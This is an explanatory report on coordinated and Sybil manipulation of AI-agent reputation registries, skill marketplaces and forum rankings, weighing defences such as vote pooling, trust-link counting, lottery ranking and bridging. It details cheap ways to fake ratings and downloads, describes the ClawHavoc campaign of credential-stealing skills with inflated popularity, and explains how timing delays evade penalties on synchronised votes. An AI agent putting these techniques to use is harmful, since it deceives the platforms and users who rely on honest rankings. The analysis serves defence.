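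Some groups' behaviour is unlikely to have an innocent explanation. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the ratings were a perfect 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, including 6,295 in one day. Most of them gave a score of 70.

The clearest case was on Base, where one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The method missed this group because it ignored funding from smart contracts, so Xiong and colleagues found the wallets through a separate analysis. Because the method can miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag independent ones, the overall percentages could be too high or too low.

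Regular sequences like these suggest the use of scripts. The study has no data on whether language models ran any of the reviewers' wallets, so it shows that people can manipulate a reputation system for agents, but not that agents do so on their own initiative.

It also isn't clear what some of the groups wanted. On Ethereum, flagged ratings were concentrated on agents that looked ready for hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of these agents, which had a valid registration file and a listed service. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 15.9 points. This is what one would expect if owners were promoting their own agents.

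On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings tended to lower scores, while on Base they made almost no difference to the typical score. Reviewers on Base had rated 11,800 agents that had no link to a registration file and so would be of little use to anyone looking for an agent to hire. These groups may have been creating the appearance of activity or running an automated rating service from many wallets, rather than promoting particular agents.

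### What a rating costs

Xiong and colleagues describe manipulation as extremely cheap. Submitting one rating cost a median of \$0.055 on Ethereum, \$0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and \$0.0027 on Base. These figures cover only the transaction fee, not the work of setting up and funding wallets, which is small for someone with a script but not zero.

The number of ratings needed depends on how many an agent already has. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, and 100 is the highest possible rating, then lifting the average to 90 takes

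$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n\,(90 - m)}{10} \right\rceil$$

extra ratings of 100, where the brackets mean rounding up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more, and an agent with 40 such ratings needs 20. On all three blockchains, the typical agent below 90 needed only one, because most agents had very few ratings. The low cost is therefore partly a sign of how little the registries were used, and it would rise if agents collected more genuine ratings.

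The registry doesn't limit scores to 100, which makes a simple average even easier to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Some reviewers on Base had already entered values in the thousands, mostly to report revenue rather than to attack anyone.

To show that the scores were worth manipulating, Xiong and colleagues compared the cost with what agents earned. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, the median total was \$0.70, about 259 times the fee for one rating. But this comparison doesn't show how much extra income a better score brings, which would be nothing if nobody looks at the scores.

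### Whether anyone relied on the scores

Xiong and colleagues didn't study whether manipulated scores led anyone to hire an agent or lose money. Their other findings suggest most of the registries' activity had little to do with hiring. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

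The researchers also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that agents commonly use to pay each other. These reviewers gave 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in a different way, but it's unlikely that many were ordinary customers.

Careful users may not look at the plain average that the study analyses, either. According to the standard, averaging all ratings is vulnerable to Sybil accounts, and the standard's summary function requires the user to choose which reviewers to include. At least one service, Helixa, calculates its own score instead of using the plain average. Xiong and colleagues point out that users who filter reviewers still have to work out which ones to trust, and that the systems for doing so mostly don't exist yet. They recommend several changes to the standard, including a limit on how much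 influence reviewers with the same funder can have.

The study gives good evidence that linked reviewers produced a large share of the ratings, but no evidence that this changed which agents got hired.

### Inflated counts in skill marketplaces

Popularity figures have been easy to fake on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw. The Stack reports that a security researcher raised their own skill's download count to more than 4,000, which made it the most downloaded skill on the site, then called ClawdHub. The site didn't check whether the same person was downloading the skill repeatedly. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let anyone move a skill to first place in ClawHub's rankings.

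Both were demonstrations by security researchers, but attackers have used the same approach. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that security companies uncovered on ClawHub around the start of February 2026. The companies attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers gave the malicious skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their downloads and ratings so that they appeared above the real ones.

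ClawHavoc is the clearest case here of attackers using false popularity to promote something harmful to agents and their owners. But the available account doesn't include the number of installations or separate the effect of the false download counts from that of the familiar names. Someone searching for a well-known skill might have picked a copy with a nearly identical name whatever its download count.

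A fixed number of fake downloads has also become less effective as the marketplace has grown. *After the Party* (2026) counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026, with a median of 515 downloads. The top 1% averaged about 20,000. The 4,000 downloads that once put a skill in first place would still have been almost eight times the median, but only about a fifth of the top 1%'s average. The higher threshold offers little protection if an attacker can generate 20,000 downloads as easily as 4,000.

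Download counts can be misleading even if nobody has tampered with the counter. For Tenable's *Download pumping*, researchers published test packages on npm, a large registry of JavaScript software. One package had no useful changes between versions, yet each new version was downloaded about 136 times. Tenable believes automated security scanners made most of these downloads. At that rate, a developer who published 100 trivial updates would collect more than 13,000 downloads even if the package had no real users.

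It is less certain that high counts lead to more installations. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) found no effect of social proof on software downloads, even though the code-sharing site GitHub has millions of fake stars. The paper warns against concluding that fake popularity is harmless, partly because agents increasingly choose and install packages with little human oversight.

That concern is reasonable but untested. Star counts hardly matter to a developer who already knows which package they want or asks a colleague, but an agent may have less other information. Researchers could test whether download counts sway agents by giving them a choice between equally good skills and randomly varying which one has the higher count.

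## Limits on accounts and votes

Before it ranks anything, a platform can limit who may vote and how often. Most such limits rely on something people have in limited supply, such as time, friends or identity documents. AI agents don't get bored and can make connections on request, so a limit that works on a human forum may do little on a forum for agents.

### Caps per account and caps per post

Forums usually allow each account one vote per post. On Reddit, a logged-in user can vote a post up or down once, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). Ten accounts can therefore give a post ten votes. A daily limit on votes per account doesn't prevent this, even if the limit is one, because each account needs to vote only once.

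A daily cap does matter to a group that promotes many posts. If each post needs $v$ votes and each account can cast $c$ votes a day, then promoting $m$ posts a day takes

$$n = \max\left(v,\; \frac{mv}{c}\right)$$

accounts, rounded up. With ten votes per post and a cap of 20 votes a day, ten accounts can promote up to 20 posts a day. Promoting 100 posts takes 50 accounts, and promoting 1,000 takes 500. The cap makes life harder for someone who sells votes to many customers, but not for an owner with one post to push.

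On a human site, the operator can set the cap just above the number of votes a keen reader would cast in a day. Agents have no such natural limit, since an agent might read a thousand posts and have a view on all of them. A low cap would still inconvenience few agents on Moltbook at present. The 13.5 million votes in De Marzo and colleagues' data average about 73 over roughly eight months for each agent that has ever posted or commented.

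A cap on how fast a platform counts votes on one post restricts a group with a single target, however many accounts the group has. Suppose a forum counts at most one vote per post every five minutes. If 1,000 accounts upvote a post at once, only 12 of their votes count in the first hour.

The cap still lets ten votes through in 45 minutes, and the first few affect ranking the most. Five votes take 20 minutes to count, and under Reddit's old formula they put a post level with a one-vote post published 8 hours and 44 minutes later. The cap also holds back popular posts. A post with 100 genuine votes in its first hour would normally have a 12.5-hour advantage over one with ten planted votes. With the cap, only 12 of the 100 count by the end of that hour, which cuts the advantage to about an hour. The other 88 take more than seven hours longer to count. Discounting only votes that look synchronised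 would spare most popular posts, if the platform can identify those votes.

### What Moltbook's limits achieved

Moltbook's instructions to agents limit how often they can post and comment, but the limits differ between copies of the instructions. The copy on Implexa allows one post every 30 minutes (every two hours for new agents) and one comment every 20 seconds, up to 50 a day. The copy in Smithery's *Moltbook* allows 50 comments an hour, while *Form Without Function* found a limit of 100 a day in archived versions from early 2026.

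Implexa's list of limits has no separate entry for votes. If only its general limit of 30 write requests a minute applies, an account can cast 43,200 votes a day. Ten accounts could then give ten votes to each of the roughly 10,000 posts that appear on Moltbook daily and still have most of their allowance left.

It is unclear how much the limits on new agents reduced their activity. From 8 February 2026, an agent could publish up to three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. *Form Without Function* compares the weeks before and after, and reports that average first-day activity fell by 88%, from 32.9 actions to 4.0. But comments fell across the whole site over the same period, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day in the first week to fewer than 10,000 on some days in the second, so first-day comments would have fallen sharply without any new rule. New agents also still averaged 3.57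 posts on their first day, above the limit of three, so either some agents got around it or the researchers defined the first day differently.

In any case, a group can avoid a 24-hour restriction by registering its accounts a day early.

The puzzle that Moltbook added later is harder to judge. After it appeared in the instructions on 25 February, the number of posts per day rose by 160% and the share marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. *Form Without Function* concludes that the puzzle failed to reduce spam. But at the same time Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents, and the spam figure covers everything agents submitted, not just what others saw. Two thirds of posts were still waiting for verification, and the number of verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, so the puzzle may have kept most of the extra posts out of sight.

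Even so, Moltbook's puzzle can't do much about coordinated agents. Unlike puzzles on human sites, which are meant to keep software out, it is designed for language models to pass. It can stop a simple script, but ten agents with one owner can each pass it. According to LM Studio's copy of the instructions, trusted agents skip the puzzle altogether.

### Why no fair-looking count is safe

Could a better scoring formula make fake accounts useless without identity checks? A *reputation function* scores each account in a network using the links between accounts, such as ratings or follows. It is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on which account is which. Counting votes is symmetric because every vote is worth the same.

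Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil accounts unless it gives everybody the same score. To see why, suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, and one of them, Robin, has the highest reputation. An attacker registers 1,000 more accounts and links them in the same pattern. One of the fakes now holds the same position in the copy as Robin does in the original. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of links, so it has to give both the same score, and the attacker ties for first place.

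AI agents make copying a whole forum less far-fetched, though most attackers would need much less. The proof assumes that accounts and the links between them take no effort to create, which used to be a poor description of any site where fake accounts had to post believable things to each other. Agents can write those conversations all day, so they bring real forums closer to that assumption.

An operator can defend against copied networks by picking a few trusted accounts and measuring everyone's reputation by how they connect to those. An attacker then gains nothing by copying a network, because no trusted account links to the copy. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric functions of this kind are safe. Researchers have since argued about how far the idea extends. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* revisits an impossibility result from 2011 and proves that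 it does not hold under a stricter definition of what an attacker gains.

### Counting trust links instead of accounts

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) applied this approach to votes. Its system, SumUp, needs a central operator who can see all the votes and the social network among the voters. It limits fake votes according to the number of *attack edges*, which are links between honest and fake accounts.

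In this example, C is a trusted account that collects the votes. A, B, D, E and F are ordinary accounts, and X1 to X10 are fake.

```
C ─┬─ A ─┬─ D
   │     └─ E
   └─ B ─── F ─── X1 ─── X2 ... X10
```

A vote counts only if it can travel along the links to C, and each link can carry a limited number of votes. Links near C can carry several because many voters share them, while links further out can carry only one. If everyone except C upvotes the same post, a simple count gives 15. SumUp gives 6, because all five ordinary votes reach C but only one fake vote can cross the link from F to X1. Adding another 90 fake accounts behind X1 would not change SumUp's result. A second link, say from D to X2, would raise the limit to two fake votes.

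The limit holds with high probability but not always, because an attack edge close to C might carry more than one vote. SumUp also uses reader feedback to reduce the influence of accounts that keep backing bad content. This would help little on Moltbook, where readers rarely downvote.

Tran and colleagues' main assumption in SumUp is that social links are hard to acquire in large numbers, so attack edges will be few. This is plausible for people who accept requests only from people they know, but doubtful for agents, whose willingness to follow each other can depend on one line in a file. Moltbook at first instructed agents to be very selective about following, then made its instructions permissive. If one agent in 20 follows back when asked, a group that approaches 200 agents has its ten attack edges.

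A stricter rule would count only links that both sides have maintained through repeated conversation, but there may be too few. *Form Without Function* found that 3.3% of interactions between agents on Moltbook were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. With so few links, many honest votes would never reach the trusted account. Links between the agents' owners might work better, since the owners are still people who know each other.

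### Account age, karma and ownership

Many forums let an account vote, or give its vote full weight, only once it has reached a certain age or earned enough karma. Reddit also uses account age and karma as evidence when it looks for spam. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) reproduces a log entry that Reddit's spam filter exposed by accident in 2021. The entry showed that the poster's account was about an hour and a half old, with negative karma and four reports. It also listed the poster's email provider, internet provider and browser.

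These thresholds rely on waiting and taking part being tedious, but an agent can do both with almost no effort. Ten agents can also supply each other's karma. If each publishes a post and the other nine upvote it, every agent gains nine points, and after 12 rounds each has gained 108. At one post every half hour, that takes less than six hours. This much mutual voting would look suspicious, so a careful owner would spread it over weeks and mix in other activity.

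An owner who doesn't want to wait for new accounts to age can buy old ones. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes this as a cheap way for brands to plant recommendations on Reddit. Age limits are still useful after a ban, because an owner without spare accounts can't replace the banned ones immediately. However, the limits also make honest newcomers wait.

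Moltbook instead asks owners to claim their agents. A screenshot of the site at launch, published by the software developer Simon Willison, shows that owners had to do this by posting a message on X. According to a copy of the instructions on ClawHub, they now have to verify an email address first. The post links each claimed agent to an X account, but social media accounts can be bought too, as IntelEye's bulk purchase showed.

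Knowing who owns each agent also makes no difference if each agent's vote still counts separately. A forum could instead give all the agents with one owner a single shared vote. In the opening example, ten upvotes would then count as one, and under Reddit's old formula the post would lose its 12.5-hour head start. The owner would have to pass as ten different people to get it back.

Some owners have good reasons to run many agents and would lose votes under pooling. How much information the ranking loses depends on how alike the agents are. By the formula given earlier, ten agents' votes with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 independent votes, so counting them as one loses little. If the correlation is 0.1, they carry as much as about 5.3 independent votes. A company whose 50 agents each work for a different employee might well be closer to the second case.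 The forum could give each of those employees a vote if it can verify that the employees exist.

*Who verifies the verifier?* (Singal, 2026) describes proposals to give agents verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that could show whose authority an agent acts under. An identifier makes an agent recognisable, but it doesn't by itself stop one person from holding hundreds of them. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found a single transaction that registered 182 agents under the ERC-8004 standard, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of all agents registered there.

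### Proving that there is a person, and only one

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says that online voting can be abused whenever one person can hold many identities, and that only a central authority had solved the problem completely. Few platforms want to be that authority. Reddit's approach in 2026 shows how much of that role a large platform was willing to take on.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy on 25 March (PPC Land, 2026). Automated accounts that follow the rules get an "[App]" label. Other accounts that show signs of automation may have to confirm that a person is behind them, and those that fail may be restricted. Reddit (2026) says such checks will be rare and that it has no plans to verify everyone.

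The methods Reddit is considering differ in what they prove. A passkey, which people typically use by unlocking their phone, shows only that "a human probably did something", in Huffman's words. One person could approve ten agents with the same phone in a few minutes. A biometric service such as World ID, which can scan a person's face and eyes, aims to show that each account belongs to a *different* person. Only the second kind of proof would stop the owner in the opening example. Reddit likes government identity checks least because it considers them the least private and least secure.

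Proof of personhood could work on a forum for agents if it applied to their owners. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World has extended its tools to verifying agents. Each owner could prove once that they are a unique person, and the forum could then pool the votes of all their agents without learning the owner's name. Bans would also be more effective, since a banned owner couldn't use the same face to verify as a new person. But people can lend or sell their verification, so an attacker could still get ten votes by paying ten strangers to verify.

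Such limits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* notes that communities that rely on pseudonyms have historically resisted mandatory identity checks. Other people may have no suitable phone or document, or may not want to give a company their biometric data. Reddit has asked Australia's High Court to review a minimum-age law, partly because it subjects adults to intrusive checks too. If a forum shows which agents belong together, it can also reveal that somebody's work assistant and their anonymous political commentator have the same owner. The forum needs that information to pool votes, but it doesn't have to publish it.

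### What Reddit removes

Reddit's rules on *Disrupting Communities* also forbid using several accounts, automation or an organised group to manipulate votes. A clarification of another rule extends the word "app" to AI agents and prohibits creating accounts "through automated or 'agentic' means", although Reddit permits posting from a single labelled automated account. A forum for agents could copy the ban on coordinated voting, though not the one on automated sign-ups.

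Reddit says it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day. According to PPC Land, Huffman said in June 2026 that the site also revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, enough to give nearly 200,000 posts ten votes each.

These numbers show that people try to manipulate Reddit on a huge scale, but not how often they succeed. Reddit hasn't said how many fake votes it misses or how long it takes to revoke the rest. If it revokes a post's fake votes after six hours, the post has already had six hours of exposure and keeps any genuine votes it attracted in that time.

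Reddit also says users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* gives the baseline as the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) gives it as the same quarter a year earlier. Reddit credits better detection, including language models that look for coordinated behaviour, but nobody outside the company can check this.

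Bought votes remain cheap. Novaknown cites a seller's price of \$0.02 per upvote and estimates that about 40 cents' worth is enough to get a post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. If Reddit revokes a fraction $q$ of the votes, each surviving vote costs

$$\frac{0.02}{1 - q}$$

dollars. Even if it revokes 90%, the 20 votes cost \$4 rather than 40 cents, which few advertisers would notice. The seller's price doesn't show how many votes survive, however, and buying ten times as many might itself attract attention.

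The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Reddit was further restricting public access to its programming interface, which scripts use, and moving outside apps to its own developer platform. This should hinder scripts more than agents, since an agent that can operate a web browser doesn't need the interface.

### Fees and proof of payment

A fee per vote applies equally to people, scripts and agents, and doesn't require anyone to prove their identity. But like a daily cap, it mainly affects accounts that vote often. At one cent per vote, someone who uses ten agents to promote a post pays ten cents. An honest owner whose agent votes 20 times a day pays \$73 a year, and would probably tell it to stop voting.

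On ERC-8004, linked reviewers wrote a large share of the ratings, and a rating cost a few cents at most. Xiong and colleagues propose that the more a score controls, the more it should cost to change. A reviewer might have to put down a deposit and lose it if somebody successfully disputes the rating, or a rating might get more weight if the reviewer has paid more for services. The deposit needs a trustworthy judge of disputes, which is hard to provide on a system designed to have nobody in charge.

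They also recommend that each rating point to a payment or completed task. If that is too much to require at first, the registry should at least show how many ratings come with and without this evidence. The test is sensible for ordinary customers, but an owner can pass it by paying their own agent. Suppose the owner sends \$100 from a new wallet to the agent, writes a glowing review and takes the money back. The proof of payment is real, but the owner has spent only the transaction fees. If a marketplace kept 5% of every payment, the same trick would cost \$5, so proof of payment is most useful where the owner can't recover all the money.

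Another recommendation is to replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, restrict scores to a fixed range and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median would stop a single absurd value from ruining a score, but fake reviewers could still control the score if they outnumbered honest ones. If an agent has four honest ratings, five fake ones are enough, and they cost about 1.4 cents in fees on Base.

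For that reason, the recommendation to limit influence per *principal*, meaning the person or organisation behind the accounts, instead of per address is important. The registry would group reviewers that have the same funder or the same verified identity, and cap what each group can contribute. It would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's group. This is like pooling the votes of one owner's agents, but with payment records in place of an identity check. Using payment records avoids collecting anyone's documents, but strangers can share a funder, and an attacker who knows the rule can fund each wallet from a different source.

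Xiong and colleagues also suggest two changes that address clutter rather than coordination: a standard test of whether a registered agent is live, with no reputation for placeholders, and a shared list that defines what each type of score measures. They haven't built or tested any of their recommendations, so it isn't yet known how much harder these would make manipulation for an attacker who adapts.

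## Changing the ranking so that coordination pays less

Limits on accounts determine which votes a platform accepts. A platform can also change how much accepted votes affect a post's ranking, so that ten votes from one owner move it less than ten votes from unrelated people. It can do this by adjusting each post's score or by changing how it turns scores into a list.

### Adding to and subtracting from the score

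In their CoSimRec simulations of news, films and music, Li and colleagues tested five adjustments separately and then in combination. In simplified notation, the adjusted score of item $c$ for user $u$ is

$$S'(u,c) = S(u,c) - \lambda_1 P(c) - \lambda_2 Y(c) - \lambda_3 D(c) - \lambda_4 R(c) + V(c, L_u)$$

Here $P$ is the item's popularity, $Y$ is how synchronised its engagement looks, $D$ is how closely its text duplicates other items, and $R$ is a rating of how risky or untrustworthy it is. $V$ is a bonus for adding variety to the user's list $L_u$, and each $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty.

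The researchers tested each adjustment in six settings: three kinds of data, each under both popularity ranking and the mixed ranking. They measured how much the share of ordinary accounts' slots taken by promoted items fell, relative to the same ranking without a defence.

Penalising synchronised engagement reduced the group's share of the slots in all six settings. The lowest confidence limit across the settings was a relative reduction of 7.9%, which would take a group from, say, 40% of the slots to about 37%. The variety bonus and the penalty on duplicate text had average effects in the wrong direction, and sometimes gave the promoted items more exposure. Discounting popularity had erratic effects.

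The credibility penalty cut exposure by more than 98% in several cases, but its risk ratings depended on whether the simulation had labelled an item as promoted, and a real platform doesn't have those labels. The combined defence did similarly well, but it included the credibility penalty, so it relied on the same labels.

A variety rule can help a coordinated group by removing posts that rank above the group's own. Suppose seven of the ten highest-scoring posts are about football, and the group's post, about a kitchen gadget, is 13th. If the platform allows only three football posts in the top ten, four drop out. The next four posts on other topics replace them, so the gadget post gets a slot without any extra votes.

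A penalty on duplicate text can have the same effect. When an earthquake strikes, many honest posts report it in nearly the same words and lose points, while a promoted post with unusual wording keeps its score. Li and colleagues' general explanation for both results is that the adjustments can change the competition without lowering the promoted items' scores. AI agents would probably make the duplicate penalty even less useful, since they can easily reword a post.

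Discounting popularity lowers the scores of the most popular items the most. This hurts the group if its items have already reached the top, but if genuine favourites are still ahead, it pulls them down and may let the group's items into the top ranks. In a ranking based only on popularity, subtracting the same fraction of every item's popularity doesn't change the order.

### Penalising votes that arrive together

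The synchrony penalty worked because it targets activity concentrated in short periods, and the group in CoSimRec acted that way. Li and colleagues assumed that the platform could measure this concentration without error, and the group didn't change its timing in response to the penalty. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on the penalty's effect than to a forecast of it.

AI agents can easily change their timing. The owner in the opening example could add a random delay to each agent's schedule, so that the ten votes arrive over two hours instead of one minute. Under Reddit's old formula, the post would still have its full 12.5-hour advantage once the last vote arrived.

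Small groups can also hide within normal variation. Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2012), in *Analysis of Probabilistic News Recommender Systems*, tested a rule that gives an article's clicks less weight if they arrive too quickly. Each new click counts as

$$\beta = \min\left(1,\; \frac{t}{a\,(c-1)}\right)$$

where $t$ is the time since the platform started watching, $c$ is the number of clicks the article has received in that time, and $a$ is the normal gap between clicks for an article on the "most popular" list.

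In one version of their simulation, about one reader in 11 clicks on a listed article, so it would have about nine clicks after 100 readers. An unlisted article with ten fake clicks therefore looks like an ordinary listed one, and its next click has full weight. With 50 fake clicks, $\beta$ falls to about 0.18. Prawesh and Padmanabhan likewise found that the rule limited the heavier manipulation but could miss the lighter one.

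Making the rule stricter would catch more small groups, but also more people who have done nothing wrong. Fans, protesters and residents sharing a flood warning all act together, and AI agents may do so simply because their heartbeats coincide. A penalty for acting in sync might well have buried the malware warning that drew the most comments in the early Moltbook data.

Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent posts, because most posts are innocent. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 posts a day and coordinated groups boost 50 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the boosted posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 145, and about 100 of those would be innocent.

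Li and colleagues recommend adding friction, reviewing the post or looking for other evidence instead of automatically suppressing it. The effect of a mild penalty depends on the ranking formula. Under Reddit's old ranking, a post with ten votes, all suspicious, loses 3 hours and 46 minutes of its 12.5-hour advantage if those votes count for half. A post with 1,000 suspicious votes would lose the same amount of time.

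A forum could instead hold a suspicious post at its current rank until a few accounts outside the group have voted for it. A real flood warning would probably get those votes quickly. But on a forum like Moltbook, where many posts get few votes, other honest posts might wait a long time.

### Drawing the list by lottery

A platform can also make small leads less valuable, without having to decide who is coordinating. Many news sites show the ten most-read articles, so the 11th gets almost none of the extra attention even if it is only one click behind. Prawesh and Padmanabhan compared this hard cut-off with a lottery in which an article's chance of being drawn is proportional to its clicks:

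$$p_a = \frac{c_a}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here $c_a$ is the number of clicks article $a$ has, and the sum covers all articles not yet drawn. The site repeats the draw until it has ten articles.

Their simulation had 200 articles that started with between 0 and 1,000 clicks, and 1,500 readers. The 11th article began one click behind the 10th, and a manipulator gave it 10 or 50 fake clicks early on. To see what those clicks are worth, suppose the two articles start with 950 and 949 clicks, and 90% of readers pick something from the list at random. Applying the simulation's rules, the 11th article can expect roughly this many clicks from real readers:

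| Fake clicks | Hard cut-off | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 135 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 135 | 14.0 |

Under the hard cut-off, the fake clicks move the article onto the list, and it gains about 134 real clicks. Two fake clicks would have been enough to get it listed. Under the lottery, ten fake clicks raise its chance of being listed from about 9.4% to 9.5%, which brings in about an eighth of a real click on average.

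The lottery produces a list of less popular articles. With these starting counts, ten articles drawn by lottery average about 670 clicks, compared with about 970 for the ten most-read. A drop of nearly a third could matter to a news site, and readers might notice it, although Prawesh and Padmanabhan call the loss small. But the lottery changed the articles' relative popularity less than the hard cut-off did.

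The lottery also gives less protection where most items have few votes. Moltbook posts average 3.2 votes. If the lottery picks ten of 200 such posts, a post with one vote has about a 1.6% chance of being picked. Ten planted votes raise that to about 16%, which is a tenfold increase but still far below a guaranteed place.

In *A complex systems perspective of news recommender systems* (2021), Prawesh and Padmanabhan let the operator choose something between the two methods by raising the clicks to a power:

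$$p_a = \frac{c_a^{\gamma}}{\sum_j c_j^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, every article has the same chance. With $\gamma = 1$, the rule is the original lottery, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the hard cut-off. In simulations with 50,000 readers, the gap between the 10th and 11th articles grew much less than under the hard cut-off, even with $\gamma$ as high as 8. But clicks became more unequal as $\gamma$ increased, and over time any value above 1 tends to favour the same few articles. A high value is also risky on a site with few votes, because going from one vote to 11 multiplies a post's weight by 11 when $\gamma = 1$ and by 121 when $\gamma = 2$.

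Of the methods in this section, the lottery probably carries over best to AI agents, because it works the same way whoever the voters are and however they time their votes. The site would have to randomise the order of the list as well as its contents, because agents in the simulation of X described earlier reacted mostly to the first few posts. Sorting the drawn posts by votes would restore much of a boosted post's advantage.

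### Giving silent accounts a say

Small groups can win partly because so few other people vote. *Equality of Voice* (Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, 2019) treats Twitter's trending topics as a series of elections in which people vote by using a hashtag. Of about 15 million American users in the data, an average of 0.052% took part in any one election, and most trends had support from less than 0.001%, or fewer than 150 accounts. The data contained only 1% of tweets, so the true numbers were probably much higher, but still a small minority of users.

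One proposal is to estimate how every user would rank the topics, including users who haven't tweeted, and then count these rankings with the *single transferable vote*. Under this system, a topic wins once it reaches a quota. Votes beyond the quota, and votes for eliminated topics, pass to the voters' next choices.

In one example, 100 voters choose two of five topics. 22 voters rank an extreme topic first, and the other 78 rank it last. It still gets the second-most first choices, because its opponents split theirs among the other four topics, which get 30, 20, 19 and 9. With transferable votes, it can't win. The quota is 34, and the extreme topic stays at 22 because every other voter ranks it last. The other 78 votes transfer among its rivals until two of them reach the quota.

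If a forum could estimate the preferences of thousands of independent agents, ten votes from one owner would hardly matter. But the method counts every registered account, including an attacker's dormant ones, so it could increase the attacker's influence on a site where one person can register thousands of accounts.

### Requiring support from accounts that usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses a stricter test of support. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, an approach known as *bridging*.

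The system estimates each rating as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where a rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". $\mu$ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous rater $u$ is compared with others. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which on X mostly corresponds to political left and right. What remains is $i_n$, the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The basic rule is that a note needs an $i_n$ above 0.40 to appear.

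The system fits these values to the ratings and penalizes large ones, five times as heavily for $i_n$ as for $f_n$, so it tends to attribute support to shared viewpoint when it can. Suppose everyone who rates a note calls it helpful, the raters are of average generosity, and $\mu$ is 0.17. If half the raters have a viewpoint of 0.5 and half −0.5, a simplified version of the calculation gives $i_n \approx 0.72$, and the note appears. If they all have a viewpoint of 0.5, it gives about 0.35, and the note stays hidden. Another thousand ratings from the same side wouldn't raise it above the threshold.

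Ten agents that always vote alike would therefore achieve little on their own. The system's weakness is that it infers an account's viewpoint from its past ratings, which the account's operator controls.

### What it takes to fake agreement

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many extra ratings from coordinated accounts would push a note over the threshold. It used X's published data up to January 2025 and looked at notes less than two weeks old. The table shows the share of these notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could push over the threshold. One column is for groups whose accounts appear to cover a moderate range of viewpoints, and the other is for groups whose accounts appear to cover the full range.

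| Note's original score | Moderate range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

A small group could therefore lift many borderline notes but few with very low scores. This is still a concern, because a misleading note doesn't always have a very low score.

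Selvam and colleagues estimate that lifting one note costs about \$30.50, of which \$30 pays for ten accounts with verified phone numbers for a month. Ten bought Reddit upvotes cost about 20 cents. But if a group used the same accounts to lift 30 notes in a month, the cost per note would fall to about \$1.50.

These figures cover only the core calculation, and X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, checks how scores change without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires several helpful ratings from each side. The first two checks make it riskier for a group to reuse accounts. Published notes also attract more ratings, which can lead to their removal. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in how secure it looks.

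X has since added a check based on their work. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. A group can't choose which notes X asks its members to rate. If X asked a random 1% of users, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost around \$3,000 per note.

Random sampling of voters would suit a forum for agents, since agents can answer requests to vote at any hour. How well it works depends on what share of the accounts the coordinated group controls. If the group has ten of 10,000 accounts, a random sample of 100 voters will usually include none of them. If the group has 1,000, the sample will include about ten. Sampling therefore works best together with limits on how many accounts one owner can have.

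Coordinated raters can also keep good notes from appearing. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings by 10,750 raters. When 20% of raters voted down helpful notes with a particular viewpoint, practically none of those notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. With polarised raters who mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough.

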